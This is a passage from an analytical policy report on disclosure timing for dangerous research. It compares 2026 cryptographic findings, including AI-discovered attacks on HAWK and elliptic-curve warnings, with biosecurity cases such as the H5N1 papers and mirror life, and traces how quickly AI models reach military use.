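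### Google withholds its circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, found a way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic-curve encryption with far fewer resources than earlier methods needed. This encryption protects cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic. Google had published similar work in full before, but this time colleagues questioned whether it should, as Gidney recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He thought it unlikely that a suitable machine would exist within years, but put the chance above 10%. If that happened, some companies, especially hardware makers, could fail to replace their encryption in time, and publishing the details of the attack might help attackers more than defenders.

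On 31 March 2026, Google published its estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break a common 256-bit curve, but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. Babbush and Neven (2026) reported in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the curve in minutes. That was about a twentieth of the number of qubits previously thought necessary. To support this claim, Google released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that one has a solution without revealing it. Babbush and Neven had a particular reason to want proof, because an unfounded estimate could damage a cryptocurrency by frightening its owners, even without a quantum computer.

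This gave defenders most of what they needed. Someone planning to replace a bank's encryption has to know roughly how large a machine could break it, but doesn't need instructions for running the attack. The White House brought its deadline forward by about five years for many organisations soon after this and other research had lowered estimates of the computing resources an attack would need.

But the secret lasted only two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, recognised the main ideas in Google's earlier papers and published circuits with similar resource requirements and slightly fewer operations of one demanding type. Gidney had expected something like this within the year. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement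 whom to threaten. Another researcher found errors in Google's public code for the proof that would have let it accept invalid circuits, and Google corrected them. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

His evidence is strong for this case but weaker for a general rule. Google had already published the main ideas, so Schrottenloher did not have to start from nothing. A result whose main ideas were unpublished might stay secret longer. The two-month delay also did little harm and gave defenders almost no benefit, because no machine could have run the circuits in 2026.

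### Full publication of HAWK and the lattice papers

In July 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published the full details and working code of an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers had offered as a challenge, the attack reduced the expected number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions proposed for real use remained impractical to break but were weaker than their designers had thought.

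Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and released the papers and code on 28 July, between four and eight weeks later. Nobody used HAWK, so there were no systems to repair. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew it from NIST's process. Longer keys could have restored its strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its small keys and signatures.

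Secrecy would probably not have lasted long here either. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team independently attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route, with the help of another AI model, GPT-5.6. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. He thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at testing ciphers, because the world was still choosing replacements for the old ones.

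The same release included a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The full cipher was unaffected. The model took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Withholding such results would leave this checking to a few people, who might issue a false warning or miss the importance of a real flaw.

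On 30 November Anthropic released four more papers, on lattices. One presents a method that could, in theory, let a quantum computer solve problems related to two of NIST's new standards faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers who had read the paper called the attack completely impractical. The attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

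Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said it published so that others could test the work and use it to guide stronger standards. It said the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with a special structure, which both standards rely on. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. Designers can act on such information for years before any attack is practical, as they did after Shor's paper.

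Even the few weeks of private review caused trouble, as rumours spread in late November that AI companies could break ordinary encryption. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted the main paper's title in scrambled form on 29 November, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. Elliot Glazer, a critic quoted there, blamed the panic on everyone who had kept the result secret, while Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the commentators who had not waited. Glazer has the better case on this result, because no user had to do anything before publication. The review did at least let a group of more than twenty cryptographers publish an assessment on the same day as the papers.

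### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the owners of systems that handle classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The NSA and two other government offices also said that these advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official confirmed the warning concerned a discovery other than those in Anthropic's lattice papers. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

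None of these officials named the affected methods. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the old ones. Soghoian objects that the lack of detail left companies to plan expensive changes based on rumours. As he understands it, the experts who know more have had to promise secrecy. Releasing too little information is also risky because a hurried replacement of encryption across the economy can interrupt important services.

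But detailed advice can give the secret away, because officials have to name the kind of encryption they want people to replace first, and attackers will read the same advice. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the methods singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The government had not confirmed this. Soviet readers had drawn a similar inference by comparing two versions of the Smyth Report.

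On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies had brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

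The announcement therefore specified what defenders should install without revealing to attackers how the weaknesses work. This is possible because the replacement already exists. If the same weaknesses had come to light in 2010, a warning to stop using the affected methods would have left most users with no standardised alternative. NIST began its eight-year effort because of a threat from quantum computers, but the work also shortened the time to defence against a threat from AI that nobody had in mind at the time.

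### Should the search itself slow down?

The government also tried to limit the research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency made the request before the rumours about broken encryption began. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

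AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) observes that the two companies appear to have continued at least some tests. In their statement, they cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser welcomes delays in disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems, but she opposes slowing legitimate research. She argues that codes become trusted by surviving open attempts to break them, and that governments can't keep mathematical discoveries inside a country or a few laboratories. Slowing research would therefore leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies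 also have an interest in continuing, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

The events of 2026 support her view on rediscovery. Two teams attacked HAWK, Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits in two months, and OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. By comparison, GCHQ was alone in having Cocks's method for more than three years, and the IBM team was ahead of academics for sixteen. AI may be reducing how long mathematical results can be kept secret, although this evidence comes mostly from leading American companies with similar tools. A service without comparable models could take much longer to rediscover a result.

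That uncertainty is also the best argument for the NSA's request. A rival that could not make the discovery alone might still steal it, and each additional result in a company's files would make theft more rewarding. A small team reduces this risk because fewer people and computers hold the details. A full pause reduces it further but also stops the search that produced the December warning. The weaknesses had existed all along, and without the warning users would have remained exposed to anyone who already knew of them. Restricting access to the results therefore seems easier to justify than stopping the work.

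Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew. If it did, it kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages while American companies relied on the same encryption. He has no evidence for this and says that only people with access to secret files could settle it. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but he thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The IBM case makes his suggestion plausible, which means that an agency deciding how long others should withhold results may itself benefit from the delay.

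### Does time to use explain what the companies withheld?

| Result in 2026 | Are the affected systems in use? | When could an attacker use it? | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum estimates, March | Yes | When a large enough quantum computer exists | Estimates and a proof | The circuits |
| Attack on HAWK, July | No | At once, against the small challenge version | Full paper and code | Nothing after a few weeks |
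| Lattice method, November | Yes, but with far smaller keys | Never, with any conceivable machine | Full paper and proof | Nothing after a few weeks |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weaknesses, December | Yes | Not stated, but no immediate threat | That they exist, and what to install | Methods and discovery dates |

How soon a result could be used does not fully explain these decisions. Anyone could run the HAWK attack on the day Anthropic released it, while Google's circuits needed a machine that nobody had built. Under a rule restricting results close to use, Anthropic would have withheld the HAWK code and Google would have released its circuits. They did the opposite, which was sensible because nobody uses HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk.

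Among results that concern encryption in use, time does matter. The companies withheld details where the attack might arrive before the defence, which is the comparison between *T* and *D* in the exposure model. Google's researchers thought that a quantum computer large enough for their circuits could conceivably exist before everyone had replaced the old encryption, whereas no one will ever build one with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits that the lattice method requires. Four decisions in nine months are a small sample, though, and the American government had a say in all of them.

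The December decision has no end date. A 90-day limit counted from the joint statement would end on 5 March 2027, before OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have finished replacing their own encryption. Waiting for federal agencies to do the same would mean keeping the methods secret until the end of 2031. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third group will probably find them well before then.

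## How does biology treat near and distant dangers?

An attack on a cipher can work the day it is published, but a paper about a virus harms nobody until someone makes the virus, which takes a laboratory and experience. Even so, American biosecurity advisers have asked for about twenty years how soon someone could misuse a result. In 2011 they wanted two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu, partly because misuse seemed close. In 2024 a group of scientists called for an end to work towards mirror life, although they thought nobody could make it for at least a decade. In both cases the lag is the time between publication and a deliberate release by a state or a terrorist group.

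### The word "directly"

The American definition of dual-use research of concern covers results that others could "directly" misapply to cause harm. The drafters intended "directly" as a test of how close a result is to use. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) approved the definition unanimously in July 2006. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2006), people who commented on an earlier draft kept asking for it to express immediacy and scope. The drafters used "directly misapplied" for immediacy and a requirement of broad consequences for scope. In slides for research universities, Amy Patterson (2012), the board's executive director, explained that the board wanted to separate research that could be "readily misused" from the much larger body that could be "eventually misused".

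In biology, a near danger is one that is few steps, as well as few years, from misuse. NSABB's guidance for authors and editors, *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, suggests asking whether an attacker would have to combine the result with other information or technology, and whether those are already available. A result that needs only things already on sale is closer to misuse than one that has to wait for another invention.

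The guidance also covers timing explicitly. Reviewers should consider whether misuse might come immediately, in the near future or years from now, do the same for the benefits, and weigh the two with both timeframes in mind. But the board gave no number of years and did not say what should follow from a short lag. It listed timing alongside the scale of the threat, the skill an attacker would need and whether countermeasures exist.

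One option in the guidance is to defer publication until "a clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint". The Californian researchers who withheld genetic data on a new botulinum strain in 2013 had an obvious endpoint, the discovery of an antidote. Existing antitoxins later turned out to work against the strain, as the National Academies recount, but nobody could know that until someone had tested them.

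### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu often kills the people it infects but has not spread easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each reported altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

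The board reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. In December it advised the journals to publish the main finding but omit details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It wanted the finding public because nobody had previously known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

In February 2012 Kawaoka and Fouchier presented further unpublished data at a meeting of the World Health Organization, and then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both researchers and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary agreed on 20 April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

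NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the standard the board had applied, which favoured unrestricted publication with two exceptions. One was for information that someone could directly misuse to pose "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety. The other was for risks so great that no benefit could justify them, however distant.

The majority judged that Fouchier's revised paper was "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters called the same paper "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the altered viruses spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. Both sides therefore considered how close the work was to misuse, but they disagreed about what the experiments had shown.

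The NSABB's change of advice is weak evidence that a longer estimated lag persuaded it. Fouchier's revision made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. That made the danger look smaller as well as further off. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he credited the change to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health.

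The majority expected the papers to help health officials watch for worrying mutations and choose strains for vaccines. The dissenters doubted that the full benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread, and viruses in nature might not follow the path taken in the laboratory. This was a good objection to the claim of an early benefit, but not to the value of the research over a decade. The majority also worried that if the United States seemed to be holding back health information, it could harm cooperation with other countries, including those where the virus was circulating. This concern did not depend on the length of the lag.

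The board's original advice could also have kept the omitted details from officials in affected countries who needed them, because no secure system existed for sharing such information with selected people. The board urged the government to build one quickly because it expected other findings to need it soon. Without such a system, members had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody, so the vote does not show how they would have treated a near danger if a private warning had been possible.

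Many critics objected to the experiments themselves, whether or not the results were published. A laboratory accident can happen as soon as the virus exists, even if no one misuses the research. According to the National Academies, safety carried as much weight as security when the White House paused funding for certain experiments of this kind in October 2014. A test based on the lag from publication to misuse would not have accounted for the danger of an accident.

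### Skill as a source of delay

The history of biological weapons suggests that finding the right paper was seldom what slowed programmes down, although the dissenters assumed that a hostile reader could act on Fouchier's paper soon. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past programmes partly through interviews with former weapons scientists, argue that the pace depended more on tacit knowledge than on published papers. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the plant needed experienced people from older sites as well as written procedures. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried and failed to make biological weapons, and used a chemical, sarin, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

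Skill was probably not the only obstacle. Aum was badly managed, and secrecy kept Soviet scientists at different sites from learning from each other. These programmes also date from before researchers could routinely order long pieces of DNA from a company, which now lets them skip some work that once took practice.

The anthrax letters of 2001 support the argument about skill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher working for the US Army, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the necessary skill, and withholding papers would not have stopped him.

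AI models could weaken this barrier by explaining some of what papers leave out, such as why an experiment failed and what to try next. The randomised trial described earlier suggests that the barrier still held for novices in mid-2025, but it did not test newer models or trained biologists who lack only one technique.

If AI does weaken the skill barrier, it will also shorten the lag for papers that are already public. An editor in 2012 could have correctly judged that few readers could use a paper, yet many more might be able to use it fifteen years later. A lag that depends on scarce skill is therefore a poor reason to assume that a published paper will remain safe.

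### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because every part would have to change at once.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should make a mirror organism (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They estimated that the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Some had previously had the long-term goal of creating one, and most had at first doubted that it posed a major risk.

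Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might be unable to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

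Defences would not solve the problem. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. Built-in safeguards could fail, or someone could later remove them. In the exposure model, *T* is ten years or more but *D* never arrives. The long lag still gives governments time to prevent anyone from making the first mirror organism.

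The benefits of making mirror bacteria also look small. Mirror molecules may be valuable as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. They wanted funders to reject projects that aim to create mirror bacteria, and governments to prevent the production of a few critical precursors, such as a complete mirror genome.

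The group published its reasoning. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article and examined both the risks of mirror life and the obstacles to creating it. Describing the obstacles carried some danger, because it could help someone overcome them. But a private warning could hardly have reached all the laboratories and funders whose plans had to change, and outsiders could not have checked it. The group limited the danger by asking scientists not to build the organism or its most important precursors, and whether anyone built these mattered more than what any paper said about them.

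Some specialists think the alarm is early or exaggerated. At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2026, individual speakers said that it was "currently premature" to identify measures to reduce the risk, that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism, and that mirror biology remained highly uncertain. The workshop reached no consensus. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, says British science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells even as they help it evade immunity. A mirror bacterium would also have less usable food.

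Adamala and colleagues had considered several of these points. Some ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. A bacterium that the immune system cannot clear might also cause disease without the adaptations that infection usually requires. These replies make the danger plausible but do not show how likely it is, since nobody has observed a mirror organism.

The uncertainty favours a narrow ban on making mirror organisms. Such a ban could prevent an irreversible disaster if the natural barriers are lower than the critics suggest, and it would sacrifice very little if the critics are right, because the work would have failed anyway. Collingridge's dilemma is also less severe here than usual, since scientists can infer much of the possible harm from how existing immune systems work. The critics have a better case against detailed controls on ingredients, because many have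 medical uses and nobody yet knows which matter most.

Scientists quickly agreed to hold back. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Stopping was relatively easy because few people were doing this research and no industry depended on it.

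But voluntary restraint may not last, and a single laboratory could break it. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a dedicated global forum to work out rules, according to ECOticias. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged American policymakers to begin work on slow measures such as legislation and treaties, and treated countermeasures as a limited fallback. In October The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules, and warned that progress in synthetic biology and AI was bringing mirror life closer. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and mirror life is ten years away, governments have two years to spare, and less if AI speeds up the biology.

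### What replaced "directly misapplied"

American policy dropped its test of how near a danger was in 2026, after two years of confusion. A revised policy issued in May 2024 changed the test's wording, but its main category of concern still depended on how much work an attacker would have left to do. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research".

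The deadline passed in early September without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health was still funding risky work on viruses. The government released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

| Policy | Main test | How it treats closeness to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Others could "directly" misapply the results | Misuse must be immediate |
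| 2024 | Someone could misapply the results "with no, or only minor, modification" | Few steps may remain |
| 2026 | The experiment aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of a listed dangerous outcome, and serious harm to society could follow | No test |

The listed outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Most of them closely match a list the NSABB drew up in 2006. The board used its list to identify research that deserved a careful look, and stressed that much of it would prove harmless. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that meets the full definition. Projects that might produce one of the listed outcomes must first be reviewed by an independent body.

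Reviewers must still make a forecast, but they now judge whether experts would expect an experiment to produce a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Virologists know more about that than about the plans and abilities of future attackers, so the new question is probably easier to answer. But applying this test can also stop research whose misuse is very remote.

A footnote in the policy lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example of making a biological agent more harmful. The federal government has thus refused to fund something that scientists expect to remain impossible for years. Under the 2012 wording, reviewers could have argued that nobody could "directly" misapply an early step towards mirror life. The new policy would probably also have changed the bird flu dispute, because the National Institutes of Health funded both projects and the researchers sought a virus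 that spread more easily between mammals. If reviewers had expected serious harm to society, they would have refused the funding, and no editor would have had to decide whether to print the results.

The policy covers papers in less detail. Funding conditions can require researchers to manage how they share information, including by alerting a publisher before they submit a manuscript. Under the policy, journals should "consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review for potentially dangerous work. It contains no time-based limit and no general power to stop publication. The position was similar in 2005, when the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" merely because they consider it sensitive. The National Academies quote that remark in a footnote to their account of the 1918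 influenza paper.

The funding ban leaves two gaps. It does not cover private research at institutions that take no federal money, and officials acknowledge that closing this gap would require new legislation. It also exempts purely computational work, including using AI to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The ban begins to apply when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor such uses of AI without banning them. A researcher could therefore publish a dangerous design that the same policy would forbid a federally funded laboratory to build.

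## How quickly does AI research reach armed forces?

To turn a published AI method into a working product, a company has to train a model, which takes months and a great deal of money. If the company then releases the model, everyone else can skip that step. It therefore makes sense to measure the lag in three parts: from paper to working model, from model to military trial, and from trial to routine use. The first part has usually taken years, and the second has shrunk to months. The third took the Pentagon's best-known AI programme about nine years.

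| Research or model | Public from | Military evidence | Lag | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that recognise images well | 2012 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven, 2017 | About 5 years | When the software first helped in the field |
| The transformer paper | June 2017 | Chinese military researchers describe ChatBIT, 2024 | About 7 years | Whether it ever entered service |
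| The transformer paper | June 2017 | US forces use Claude in operations, early 2026 | About 8½ years | How much the model contributed |
| Meta's Llama | February or July 2023 | ChatBIT, March or June 2024 | 8 to 16 months | Whether it ever entered service |
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | A Chinese unit asks for a cyber range that works with DeepSeek, March 2025 | About 2 months | Whether anyone delivered it |
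| Anthropic's Claude | March 2023 | US operations, early 2026 | About 3 years | Which version the forces used |

Only the two rows on Claude end at a reported operational use. The others end at a new programme, a research paper or a purchase request, so the lag to first operational use could be longer than listed. It could also be shorter, because armed forces may have secretly used some of these models earlier.

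### From paper to working model

In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) points out that until then computer vision had done too badly on basic tests for reliable commercial use, let alone warfare. Five years after the contest, the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme to detect objects automatically in drone footage. But the lag is about thirty years if measured from the 1980s, when researchers published the main methods behind the network. Most of that time passed before computers were fast enough and anyone had collected enough labelled pictures.

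The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others. It underlies ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and most other language models. The paper reported a working translation system, so by one measure the first part of the lag was zero. But the public did not have a model that could answer a staff officer's questions in ordinary language until ChatGPT was released, more than five years after the paper.

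Outsiders can easily date these starting points but not the first military use. Internal emails leaked in 2018, for example, showed an effort to hide Google's role in Project Maven.

### How much computer vision ends up in military products?

Two groups have tried to trace the whole field instead of one programme. Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues published the larger study in *Nature* in 2025. In an earlier version, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), they linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's most influential conference to more than 23,000 later patents, then searched the patents for surveillance-related words. LatestLY quotes their finding that the number of papers linked to such patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Nature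 Asia (2025).

The fivefold rise is a count, so some of it may reflect a growing field. Extracting data about people is also a very broad category, which would include software that helps a car avoid pedestrians. But a search for surveillance words misses patents that don't use them, and Kalluri and colleagues found that researchers often describe people as "objects". The study is good evidence that the field supplies surveillance technology, but it covers armed forces only indirectly and, like other patent studies, doesn't show whether the technology was used.

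Garcia and Katirai studied the sponsors of the field's three main conferences. They collected sponsor lists for 36 editions held between 2004 and 2024 and, after removing universities, publishers and similar organizations, were left with 469 companies and research institutes. They checked each sponsor's website, searched the web for evidence of military or surveillance work, and compared the names with six public databases. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and surveillance ties without military ones for another 70 (15%). About three in ten of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

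A sponsor counts as military if any part of the company does military work, even if its computer-vision team does none. One author did most of the labelling. The sources favour companies documented in English, which may partly explain why 38% of American sponsors count as military, compared with only 9% of Chinese ones. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that sponsorship cannot prove that a particular result led to a particular weapon.

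At the largest conference, more than 78% of the few sponsors in 2009–2011 had military ties. Organisations with military business were therefore already watching the field when the 2012 breakthrough came, and some could presumably use it quickly. Surveillance companies began sponsoring the conference in about 2014, as face recognition became accurate.

One of their cases shows how directly research can reach a customer. In 2020 a conference workshop on fairness in face recognition ran a contest to reduce errors related to gender and skin colour, which drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company whose main clients include the Israeli authorities, paid the prizes and labelled the images. An editor who read the entries would have seen work on reducing bias, which a company also needs if its cameras must recognise people whom existing software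 often confuses.

### ChatBIT: a military version of Llama

ChatBIT is the best-documented case of a released model reaching a military trial. Pomfret and Pang (2024) report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers built it on Meta's Llama to gather intelligence and answer military questions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

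The lag between Llama's release and the ChatBIT paper is uncertain because sources disagree on both dates. Pomfret and Pang date the paper to June 2024, as does RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), but the notes to Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) place it in a journal's March issue. All three sources name Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, but Pomfret and Pang give its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. Cheung also describes a model trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which fits the first Llama better. Depending on the dates used, the lag ranges from eight months (July 2023 to March 2024) to sixteen (February 2023 to June 2024).

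The researchers adapted the model with 100,000 records of military dialogue. In their tests, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on two standard scores that measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue will tend to use the expected military wording, so a better score is weak evidence that a commander could rely on its advice. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work and Vicuna did not, but an analyst could have found the same information on the laboratory's website.

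Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Meta had an interest in playing the episode down, and the comparison is slightly misleading because Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens, so the researchers did not need to. Their small dataset suggests that ChatBIT added little to Llama, but it also shows that a military laboratory could start without much data.

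Other Chinese groups' work was further from military use. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program reacted to the opponent's manoeuvres. In a simulation, this raised the system's scores by about 25–31%. A group at the arms maker Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in exercises. Papers and simulations cannot establish Cheung's conclusion that such adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities. The ChatBIT paper did not specify whether ChatBIT had entered service.

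### DeepSeek and the procurement notices

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that reasons through problems step by step. In March a PLA unit in Anhui province published a notice for a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise attacking and defending computers. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

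Two months is too short a time for an army to discover a need, study a new model and design a system around it. The unit probably already wanted a language model and named the most talked-about one. Military interest in such models predates R1. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises an investigation by two US House committees, describes an October 2024 notice seeking models from another Chinese company, Zhipu, for use on a military office network. The two months therefore measure how fast buyers can add a new model to an existing plan.

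More requests for DeepSeek followed. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months, although buyers post around 25,000 notices of all kinds on the procurement platform every day. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 (The Jerusalem Post) but could not verify all those Cheung and Lau had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). In August 2025, one unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another notice was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

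A procurement notice records what a buyer wants. A supplier must still win the contract, deliver the system and get it to work, and soldiers must then use it. McFaul and Bresnick, whose centre at Georgetown University has analysed thousands of these documents, say the documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it likely that the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but based this on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system.

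The evidence of trials is stronger. Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects have begun, and a senior designer of Chinese fighter aircraft said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that many procurement notices set short development times, which let units test ideas quickly and at relatively low cost.

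Speed may also depend on the supplier. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, perhaps because they respond to new technology faster than state firms. But CSET found 2,857 PLA contract awards for AI more generally from 2023 and 2024, and eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or defence research institutions.

### Why a released model saves more time than a paper

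A military laboratory that has only the paper must collect and clean a huge body of text, obtain thousands of chips, work out the many settings the paper omits, and train the model, perhaps several times. It can then adapt the model to military work. If the laboratory can download an open-weight model, it can skip these steps and start by adapting that model.

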